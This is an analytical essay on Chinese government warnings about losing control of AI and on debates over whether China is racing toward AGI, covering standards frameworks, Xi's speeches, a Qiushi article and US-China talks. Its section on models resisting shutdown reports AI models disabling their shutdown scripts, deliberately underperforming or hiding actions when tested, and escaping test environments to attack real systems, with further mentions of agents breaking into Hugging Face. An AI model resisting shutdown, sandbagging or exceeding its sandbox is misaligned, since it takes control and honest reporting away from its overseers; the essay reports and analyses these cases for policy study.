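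The Jamestown Foundation's argument is also hard to disprove, because it counts language models, agents and basic research as steps towards AGI, so almost any ambitious AI policy would confirm it. A more useful test is whether China does something that only a government aiming at AGI would do, such as concentrating scarce chips in one laboratory at the expense of hospitals and factories. ChinaTalk proposed a similar test in early 2025, and national programmes since then have mostly done the opposite.

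The record is consistent with a government that supports AGI research as one option among many and organises its policy around adoption. Under the five-year plan, leading companies get more freedom to choose their technical route when they work on state projects. Such a government can let founders like Liang decide whether to pursue AGI, invest in them if they succeed and lose little if they fail. Liang can then pursue AGI with official approval, even though no official has a target that depends on his success.

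## Official warnings about loss of control

Although China's national AI plans hardly mention AGI, Chinese officials have warned since 2023 that people could lose control of AI. Diplomats raised the danger first, followed by a standards committee and then Xi Jinping. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal added that AI might threaten human survival.

### Diplomats and the first two frameworks

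In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". According to MIRI, he also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October, the foreign ministry backed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

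Zhang was clearly talking about machines that people might need to stop, only four months after GPT-4 came out. But these speeches were for foreign audiences and did not commit any Chinese company to anything.

A text more relevant to Chinese companies followed in September 2024, when the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework warned that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control. The Straits Times identifies this as China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a framework. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found the treatment of risks from the most advanced AI substantial. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance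 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 framework as closer to a declaration of goals and principles.

The September 2025 edition added a scenario in which an AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. Such a leap could deprive developers of the warning that slower progress might give them. The edition also added a general principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer found more coverage of jobs and the misuse of open-source models in this edition.

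Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained the new principle in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website. According to China Daily, Wang called it a "major leap" in thinking about governance and said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The commentary linked AI policy to human survival on an official website a year before the *Qiushi* article, though mainly for readers who follow regulation.

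Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the government was still undecided about it.

### Xi Jinping takes up the term

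Xi warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, makes this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on that summer's World AI Conference.

In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system flaws. The term could cover an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake, which is a more limited concern than an AI that seeks power. The guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's decisions. That will be hard to apply, because an agent saves work only if it can take many steps without asking.

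Xi went further on 17 July 2026, in his first speech in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. MIRI quotes him as saying that AI was advancing at "staggering speed" and that people must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi described loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had previously made his most detailed remarks on AI in closed Politburo sessions.

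Xi also referred to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within AI systems, and secondary ones arise from their use and its effects on society. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that he placed these risks prominently, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Arcesati thinks the phrase could reflect a worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably, but she finds it unclear whether the leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

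In the speech, Xi placed no limit on what Chinese labs may build. He repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, although Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China points out that the risks of publishing models grow as the models improve.

### Models that resist shutdown

TC260 presented the third edition of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement. It says people should watch whether the trend's speed and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control, and calls for research into common rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks".

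In 2024 the drafters had described a future machine that might become self-aware. In 2026 they cite industry reports about models that already exist:

- Some models refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the script that was meant to stop them.
- Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems in order to get a better score.

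The drafters don't name a developer, but the last example closely resembles the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. They list this behaviour alongside hallucinations as an inherent flaw of models. That makes loss of control a more practical matter, because an engineer can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command without deciding whether it is conscious.

The same document uses 安全 (safety or security) broadly. It lists foreign export controls on chips and software, such as American ones, as a safety risk alongside models that resist their operators. It also makes innovation and development the "first priority".

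The framework is guidance, not law. Interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He said the framework puts new emphasis on agents because, since late 2025, models have shifted from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's mistakes can now affect the physical world.

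### The *Qiushi* article

The strongest official language so far is in Qing Yuan's article on the global governance of AI in *Qiushi* (issue 22, 16 November 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. He or she adds that AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that grave risks to human survival might even appear.

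Qing Yuan uses "already" only for the signs of escape and describes the threat to human survival as a possibility. The warning takes up one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons, but Qing Yuan calls this danger "even more alarming" than the others.

The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), comes with no post or institution. It is probably a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles their staff write together. If so, the editors probably approved the warning carefully and it is not just one scholar's opinion, though it still would not commit the government to anything.

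*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Matt Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Sheehan's judgement seems right because, although the idea was not new, *Qiushi* gave it more authority and put it before Party officials.

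On 27 November the journal's website published a digest of the article under a different byline. The digest links to the original and repeats its first part almost word for word, including the sentence on human survival, so it is not a second warning. But the editors kept that sentence after foreigners had noticed it.

#### Explosion or burst

The Chinese term translated here as "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发 (*zhìnéng bàofā*), in which *bàofā* can mean an eruption, an outbreak or a burst. An intelligence explosion depends on AI improving itself, but a "burst of intelligence" could mean only fast progress. According to the LessWrong post, some Chinese readers take the term in this looser sense. Another common translation, 智能爆炸, uses the ordinary word for an explosion and would have been less ambiguous.

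The stronger meaning fits the article better, because Qing Yuan describes AI as able to improve itself and says that advanced agents show signs of continual self-evolution, which existing tests cannot easily predict. The choice of translation matters mainly for judging whether the Party's journal expects recursive self-improvement to lead to a sudden take-off, since the warning concerns human survival in either translation.

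#### What Qing Yuan proposes

Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools that find security flaws, trace their origin and detect deepfakes. He or she also thinks each country should choose its own rules, draw safety red lines and leave industry room to experiment. Like Xi in his speech, Qing Yuan calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for help with computing power and training in developing countries.

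None of this would slow AI development. Qing Yuan complains that the technology keeps advancing faster than governance, but proposes speeding up governance in response. Qing Yuan wants innovation and risk control to advance together, as in the official formula on development and security.

Because governments distrust one another, Qing Yuan also advises them to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This advice fits poorly with the warning, though it may be sensible diplomacy. If frontier models are already slipping out of control, governments may not have years to build trust by working on less sensitive subjects. Qing Yuan doesn't explain where the red lines should be or what should happen when a model crosses one.

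### The rejection of a slowdown

Two months before the *Qiushi* article, Chinese officials and state media rejected American calls to slow AI down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that developers "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The *Global Times*, a nationalist Party-owned newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic.

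Yet the *Global Times* had also reported the warnings behind those calls. Cowhig (2026) translates the opening of its report, which Guangming Online carried on 10 September, in *2026*, a post on a translation blog. The report relays "chilling concerns" from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In the part Cowhig translates, the newspaper does not dismiss these concerns. This doesn't show that the editors believed the researchers, since alarming headlines attract readers. But it suggests that the newspaper objected more to slowing down than to the idea that AI could escape control.

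Agreeing to a slowdown while American labs are ahead could make their lead permanent. Chinese officials also had reason to distrust a proposal from Amodei, who had called the Communist Party a threat in his essay, even if they shared some of his fears.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out his view in an essay published on 13 September in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. Lee counts six categories of risk in the essay. Political security comes first. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use fake audio and video, along with automated accounts, to sharpen divisions in society, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Cyberthreats come second. The essay doesn't mention human extinction.

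Chen also wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to the systems that China's critical services depend on. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, The Straits Times reports. He was mainly concerned that enemies could use such models against China, not that the models themselves might threaten everyone. In response, he proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology. A spy chief can be expected to put hostile powers first, so the essay is a poor guide to what scientists or technical regulators fear most, though it is better evidence of what the security services would do with more power over AI.

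TC260 published its examples of models resisting shutdown the next day.

### How the two positions fit together

The two positions had already appeared together on 24 July in a commentary by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website about the Hugging Face break-in. Its headline is about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10–20%, and Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. Zhong concludes that more and more people consider the danger real.

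Zhong then insists on continuing to develop AI while governing it faster. Zhong considers European rules too strict for innovation and American policy too dependent on the market and too careless about safety, and presents the break-in as proof of the American failing. This lets Zhong take loss of control seriously without questioning how fast China is developing AI.

One accident at OpenAI is weak evidence for blaming American policy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment the following month, though China's policy is different. An official Chinese investigation of that case would be better evidence of concern than another commentary on an American lab.

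Lee explains the combination by contrasting the American and Chinese debates. Americans argue about safety and speed, especially whether AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone can test them. Chinese officials are more concerned with control and speed. They want AI to spread quickly without weakening the Party's hold on information and society. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of State Security mostly handle control, while the state planning agency and the industry ministry promote adoption. Lee acknowledges that these roles overlap, and judges that the officials and scientists who focus on frontier risks have much less authority than either group.

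The Chinese government can fear loss of control and oppose a slowdown without contradiction if it expects monitoring and emergency measures to keep up with AI. TC260 is not sure that they will, since it warns that AI's speed may itself exceed human control. If that happened, better monitoring might not be enough, and the government would have to consider slowing down. Zhang Jun's stop button implies that there is a point at which someone should press it, but neither Xi's speech as quoted nor the *Qiushi* article identifies that point.

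### Concern, leadership or a wider idea of control

Specialists disagree about why Xi took up the subject in July. Schaefer concludes that AI regulation and ethics have become substantially more important within the government, and she expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. China has moved somewhat in that direction. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The export restrictions China proposed in October may be another sign. But Arcesati had warned in July that such limits might come from fear of losing know-how to foreigners rather than fear of misaligned AI.

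Lu puts more weight on China's ambition to lead global AI governance. She argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind the frontier. Now that the models are approaching it, she says, China has to engage with dangers that worry other countries if it wants to be a credible leader. The setting of Xi's speech supports her argument, because the conference coincided with the founding of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. *Qiushi*'s warning also appeared in an article about global governance, published three days before Xi met Donald Trump.

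Diplomatic aims explain the speeches better than they explain the frameworks. TC260 described power-seeking AI in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind, and details about models that deliberately underperform in tests have little diplomatic use. These passages suggest that some of the government's technical advisers are worried about such behaviour, whatever the leaders hope to gain abroad. Officials can want to lead and also be worried. Lu herself leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

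Arcesati points to another possible meaning of "human control". The day before Xi's speech, *Qiushi* published an essay that seemed to extend the term to preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. On this view, a society could lose control by letting AI decide too much, even if no machine disobeyed. The official term "controllable" (可控) is similarly broad and can also refer to political control. Lee asks whose control Xi means, and for Chen Yixin the answer is plainly the Party's.

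This wider idea probably explains why political content and foreign models still come before rogue AI in Chen's essay. But it can't explain everything, since a model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem for any operator, whatever their politics. The evidence fits a government in which technical advisers fear loss of control and leaders now repeat the warning, but the security services have other priorities.

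A binding rule would be better evidence of official concern about loss of control than further speeches. Such a rule could require regulators to test new models for resistance to shutdown and allow them to block Chinese models that fail. That would burden Chinese companies and go beyond what either diplomacy or censorship requires.

### What the talks with the United States produced

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that China and the United States agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic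 strategic dialogue.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then spent three days in Washington and met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments described the results differently.

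| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November; a channel for communicating about incidents | Xi called for joint efforts against misuse and for AI to stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans should stay involved in military decisions | A short official record with little further detail |

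Trump had begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't mean that the governments agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry attached importance to his new term. The ministry's response was polite, but it did not adopt the term.

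Neither government agreed to slow down. Before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The Chinese foreign ministry's reaction to Amodei's proposal suggests Trump was right about China. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, had argued days earlier that the two countries still had plenty to discuss without a slowdown.

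The incident channel is the most practical result. If agents escaped from an American lab and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. A quick message through the channel could prevent them from retaliating. The channel goes beyond Qing Yuan's advice to begin with public health and disaster relief, because a government using it might have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of an AI system.

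## Whether there is a race to AGI inside China

Foreign analysts have argued since 2025 about whether China is racing to AGI. They mostly read the same documents and quote the same founders. Much of the disagreement arises because some use "China" to mean only the government, while others include the companies.

### The analysts' dispute

Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, published *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most influential policy advisers in China did not think AGI was imminent and considered current methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign that they were funding anything like the Manhattan Project. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the real race was between American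 companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

Almost all of this evidence is about the government. The article in The Wire China mentions Chinese labs mainly for the success of their models, so it doesn't show whether the labs are racing one another.

In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, calls it a puzzle that Chinese founders talk about AGI so often while policymakers seem unconcerned. He thinks this is because officials are unsure whether current methods lead to AGI, expect China to catch up quickly if America gets there first, and see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which he says nobody "won".

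Chan also said that a government racing to AGI would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stop labs from publishing their best models. So far Beijing has done little of this. According to Brookings, it limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington relaxed its controls. Chan saw no sign of it taking over private data centres. Whether it will stop labs from publishing models is less clear. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that officials were considering export restrictions on advanced models, although lab leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing theirs.

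Chan's signs are good for detecting a sprint. But a government that wanted AGI eventually, and on Chinese chips, might show none of them.

Chan is less convincing when he argues that official texts use the Chinese term for AGI to mean only versatile AI. His main example is a 2023 *People's Daily* article that explained the term after the Politburo used it. In the passage he translates, the newspaper says general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as people do, which is closer to AGI than to a chatbot with many uses. In April 2026, a month after the five-year plan mentioned AGI, he still told a US congressional committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

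Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also holds that adoption comes first, citing two political meetings as evidence. He reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, speaking from the audience at an event in Washington, asked why the American lead had not already destabilised relations. If Xi Jinping believed what American labs say about AI, Krejsa said, he would find even a slim lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart answers that China's leaders have a different race in mind. A year later, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) similarly describes officials who want widespread AI use that they can monitor and steer.

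Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He sees adoption and advanced research as parts of the same plan, so promoting one doesn't imply neglecting the other. He also treats companies as instruments of state policy. When the investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua professor, Dai Jifeng, to build an AGI venture that would compete with DeepSeek, Johnson saw private capital aligning with the Party's priorities.

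The timing makes this doubtful for the older labs. Zhipu's founders set out to build thinking machines in 2019, and Liang Wenfeng was buying AI chips that same year. The first state-backed AGI institute opened in 2020, and Beijing's city government published its AGI measures only in 2023. Johnson can cite the disputed phrase in the earlier 2017 plan, but a few words in a list of research topics are unlikely to have inspired either company.

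William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET also reject the idea that China is choosing between adoption and AGI. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms for AGI used interchangeably. Responding to American commentators who had praised China's practical approach, CSET agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI. But it said the state had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI and was backing several routes to it, including language models, systems modelled on the brain, and robots. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that China supports robots both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

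CSET's position fits the 2026 five-year plan best, since the planners mentioned AGI in the same sentence as agents and robots. But it is easy to overstate, because a government that expects too few workers has reason to pay for robots whether or not it is seeking AGI. A government also spreads money over several routes when it doesn't know which will work or how long it will take. Hannas and Chang may well be right that the state backs a search for AGI, and Loke may well be right that this is not a race.

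### Revisions in 2026

The five-year plan prompted the most important change of view. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian concludes from the plan's wording that analysts can no longer take the term "AGI" to mean only versatile AI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and attributes the push for AGI to scientists and companies, who describe their research in the language of AI Plus to win official support.

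Some Chinese labs have reported relevant research without calling it recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that fed its own experience back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. If Qian is right, counting mentions of AGI in policy texts, as both Chan and Johnson do, is a poor way to measure the effort.

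Like Wang, Qian contrasts American hopes for self-improving software with a slower Chinese route to AGI through the physical world. DeepSeek is now an exception because Liang leaves robots until last.

Thompson consulted a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (September 2026) and found that the old certainty that China was uninterested in AGI was weakening. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. But he called himself an outlier and did not claim the same about the government.

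### Whether AGI is attainable soon

Anyone who believes there is a race to AGI inside China must believe four things, the first being that AGI is attainable soon. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, has come closer than most to saying so. At a state-backed forum in March 2026, she told officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). She said developers could already see a practical path to it. Zhipu has since said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

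Some investors have also begun to take AGI more seriously. In 2024, Allen Zhu, a well-known venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional". ChinaTalk quotes him as saying a year later that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

Chinese founders, however, rarely predict when AGI will arrive, and they avoid the very short timelines that some American executives offer. Liang gave his investors no date, although one would have helped him sell shares. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Most heads of the leading labs seem to believe that AGI is attainable, but it is much less clear whether they expect it within a few years. There is little sign that senior officials expect it that soon.

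### Whether arriving early brings an advantage

Liang gave the best argument for seeking an early lead when he said progress might become non-linear, since the first lab to reach that point could pull away from the rest. Xi's call to "win superiority" in AI also implies that being ahead matters, though he was speaking of AI as a whole, not AGI in particular.

Most of the evidence suggests that there is no race to AGI inside China. Zhang Peng of Zhipu told an interviewer, according to Geopolitechs, that he did not expect the four or five leading developers to shrink to one, because the market is large and there are many paths to try. At the AGI-Next summit, Yang Qiang compared AI with the internet, which began in America before China caught up and produced WeChat. In her 2026 contribution to the report by Graylin and colleagues, Loke argues that by building its strategy on openness, the Chinese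 government rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

Some foreign specialists share this view. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that no country could keep AGI to itself as a superweapon, because rivals would soon reproduce it. His argument is a forecast about AGI, not evidence of what people in China believe.

The labs' conduct is better evidence. DeepSeek publishes its models, and Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, a direct competitor. Chorzempa says that the labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security, which suggests that they don't see coming second as a serious disadvantage. So belief in a lasting advantage has the least support of the four parts, and without it "race" is a poor description of the labs' behaviour, even if they compete hard.

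### Whether Chinese rivals matter

China has many rival AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that a wider group of Chinese developers increasingly matches DeepSeek's advances. No single company dominates the lists of the best models. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that the top Chinese model in Stanford University's AI Index in March 2026 was ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, 2.7% behind the American leader.

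The field is shrinking, however. Graylin saw more than 100 models at the Shanghai expo in 2025 and far fewer a year later. Companies that fear being forced out of the market have a strong reason to watch their domestic rivals.

When lab leaders talk about the frontier, they usually compare themselves with Americans. In *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu took the AGI-Next question about a Chinese lead to mean overtaking the United States, as did Lin Junyang when he answered it. Liang likewise measures the gap between DeepSeek and the best American models in months. He mentions Chinese competitors when discussing prices or how many companies will survive.

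A race to AGI also requires labs to believe that their rivals are pursuing it. Qian reports that many AI governance researchers in China believe that DeepSeek, and now perhaps Zhipu, are the only labs pursuing AGI, and that MiniMax's peers see it as purely commercial. If the labs share these beliefs, DeepSeek has few Chinese rivals in a race to AGI. Chinese labs do compete with each other, but there is better evidence that they compete for customers, capital and staff than that they are racing to AGI.

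### Whether the contest would outlast the American rivalry

Curiosity and profit would give the founders reason to pursue AGI even without a rivalry with the United States. For example, ChinaTalk quotes Eddie Wu's reasoning that AGI could do more than 80% of what people do, that wages make up half of the world's output, and that AGI would therefore create the largest industry in the world.

The desire for national standing is harder to separate from competition with America. Tang Jie has spoken of an "aim to lead the world", and Liang wanted China to contribute original work instead of copying it. The AI work that Chinese scientists would have to match has mostly been American, so this motive would probably weaken somewhat if American labs dropped out, though a country can want respect for its science without wanting to defeat anyone.

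The dates support the view that the ambition arose independently. Zhipu's founding and Liang's chip purchases came before Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the controls cannot explain them. DeepSeek and Moonshot both date from 2023, after the controls and after ChatGPT. Their timing fits excitement about the technology, the hope of profit and the wish to answer an American challenge equally well. However, by 2019, when Zhipu was founded, the first Trump administration had already punished the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and Loke traces Beijing's rethinking of its technology policy to those years.

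#### What the chip controls changed

The controls have given some people in China a reason to compete but made it harder for them to do so. In his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says that they slowed Chinese labs in the near term by making large amounts of computing power hard to get. He says they also shocked the government into a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. That program shows what the Chinese state does when it is in a hurry, and so far it has not done the same for AGI.

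The controls also influenced which kind of AGI people pursue. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the controls forced Chinese researchers to consider alternatives to ever-larger language models. Qian suspects that some of the enthusiasm for robots also comes from the chip shortage, since people with few chips would find a theory of AGI that depends less on them appealing.

An end to the rivalry might therefore make AGI research in China both faster and less patriotic. Chinese labs would get American chips, and the companies that want AGI could run larger experiments. The state would no longer fear that foreigners would cut China off, so it would have less reason to treat DeepSeek as a national champion.

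### If American labs paused

A pause by American labs is a narrower case than an end to the rivalry. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies proposed something like it in July 2026, when they asked the US government to help "pace" the industry after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. The table gives the likely effects on a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot if American labs stopped training more capable models but kept selling the ones they had, and Washington kept its chip controls.

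| Pressure | Before it caught up | After it caught up |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's wish to build AGI | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Investors and the need for revenue | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a better chance of winning American labs' customers |
| Other Chinese labs | Unchanged | Probably stronger, since only they would still be moving |
| The American lead | Still there to close | Gone |
| American work to learn from | Existing models and papers | Nothing new |
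| Shortage of chips | Unchanged or slightly eased | More serious, because going first takes more experiments |
| National standing | A chance to draw level | A chance to lead |

At first very little would change. Chinese labs would keep closing the gap with American labs, which Graylin puts at two to three months and Liang at one to two years. American labs would compete less for chips, so Nvidia might have more to sell to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Moonshot has allegedly trained models.

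After that the labs would have nobody to follow, and DeepSeek would no longer save computing power by being behind. Chinese labs have also used distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2026, argues that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the American labs might slow everyone, with no need for a treaty.

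That article acknowledges that this is speculation. Chan grants that distillation helps Chinese labs but says that its benefits are limited and that the labs' published research contains real innovations. These positions are compatible. Chinese labs would probably advance more slowly without American models to learn from, but those that can invent new methods would not have to stop.

DeepSeek and Moonshot may differ in whether they would want to go on past the American frontier. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, translated in The Low Down, Liang says that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, which he thinks would be enough to support a listed company. DeepSeek could therefore afford to stop, and if it carried on, the most likely reason would be that Liang wants to build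 AGI, as he has said since 2023.

Moonshot's position is more commercial. According to Chorzempa, its stated goals are AGI and globalisation. Graylin found that chatbots earn Chinese labs little at home and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, where they compete with American companies. Those companies would be much easier to beat if a pause stopped their models from improving, which could give Moonshot a stronger reason to push ahead.

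The government would probably not hold either company back for America's sake. Hajdari found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays the *Global Times* in saying that Chinese experts think both sides of the American debate about slowing AI want to contain China. People who think this way might suspect that an American pause was a trap, but they might equally welcome it as an opportunity.

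Chinese companies would very likely keep competing with each other during an American pause. They would probably still do some work on AGI, but more slowly, and DeepSeek would be the most likely to continue. The judgement about DeepSeek is based heavily on what one person, its founder, has said and done. No Chinese lab has yet led the field long enough to show how it behaves with nobody ahead of it.

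### A race among firms or a race led by the state

In a race among firms, the companies choose the goal and pay for most of the work, whereas in a state-led race the government sets the goal, directs chips and people towards it, and judges success by comparison with other countries. DeepSeek's funding shows how a race among firms can gradually become a state-led one. Sinocism (2026) reports that Liang's own 20 billion yuan was the largest contribution to the first funding round, but that by October state investors were supplying more than a quarter of the second round.

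The investors bought into a company that already had its goal, so the evidence still suggests that firms are leading the race, though this may change. An article from China-US Focus argues that AGI is so uncertain and requires such large investments that the usual picture, in which industry leads and the state only supports or regulates, is increasingly inadequate. Graylin adds that DeepSeek's valuation already depends partly on an expectation that the state will back the company.

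Whether the state leads the race matters a great deal for any agreement to slow down. If it did, the government that signed the agreement would have the power to stop the race. The agreement would also remove much of its motive, because it would be racing mainly to keep up with the United States. The danger is that a government that believed AGI would bring a decisive advantage would be tempted to continue in secret, so the other side would want to inspect data centres and count chips.

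If companies are leading the push for AGI, Beijing would have to make them comply with any limit, and they would still have their own reasons for wanting AGI. But Beijing has more power over companies than Washington does. It can block a model's launch, and it now owns part of DeepSeek. Companies might welcome a limit that also bound their Chinese rivals. Victor Chen of DeepSeek said that AI could not slow down because some company would always go ahead, and a national rule is the obvious remedy for that.

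Enforcing such a rule would still be difficult. A ban on "AGI research" would miss labs that do the work under another name, as Qian's examples show, so the rule would have to cover something measurable, such as the size of training runs or how much research AI does without people. Chinese labs also train models in other countries, where Chinese inspectors have less access. In China, local leaders would have reason not to enforce the rule, because their superiors assess them on jobs, tax revenue and innovation. Any company could also keep developing an open-weight model that a rival had published before the rule took effect.

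The timing of a limit on AGI could matter as much as its design. AI Frontiers finds no coherent official story in China about what transformative AI would mean. As long as that is true, Beijing has no AGI programme to give up, which should make a limit easier to accept, but it also has less reason to put money and political effort into enforcing one. If the leadership came to share Liang's belief in AGI, it would better understand why a limit might be necessary, but it would also want to build AGI first.
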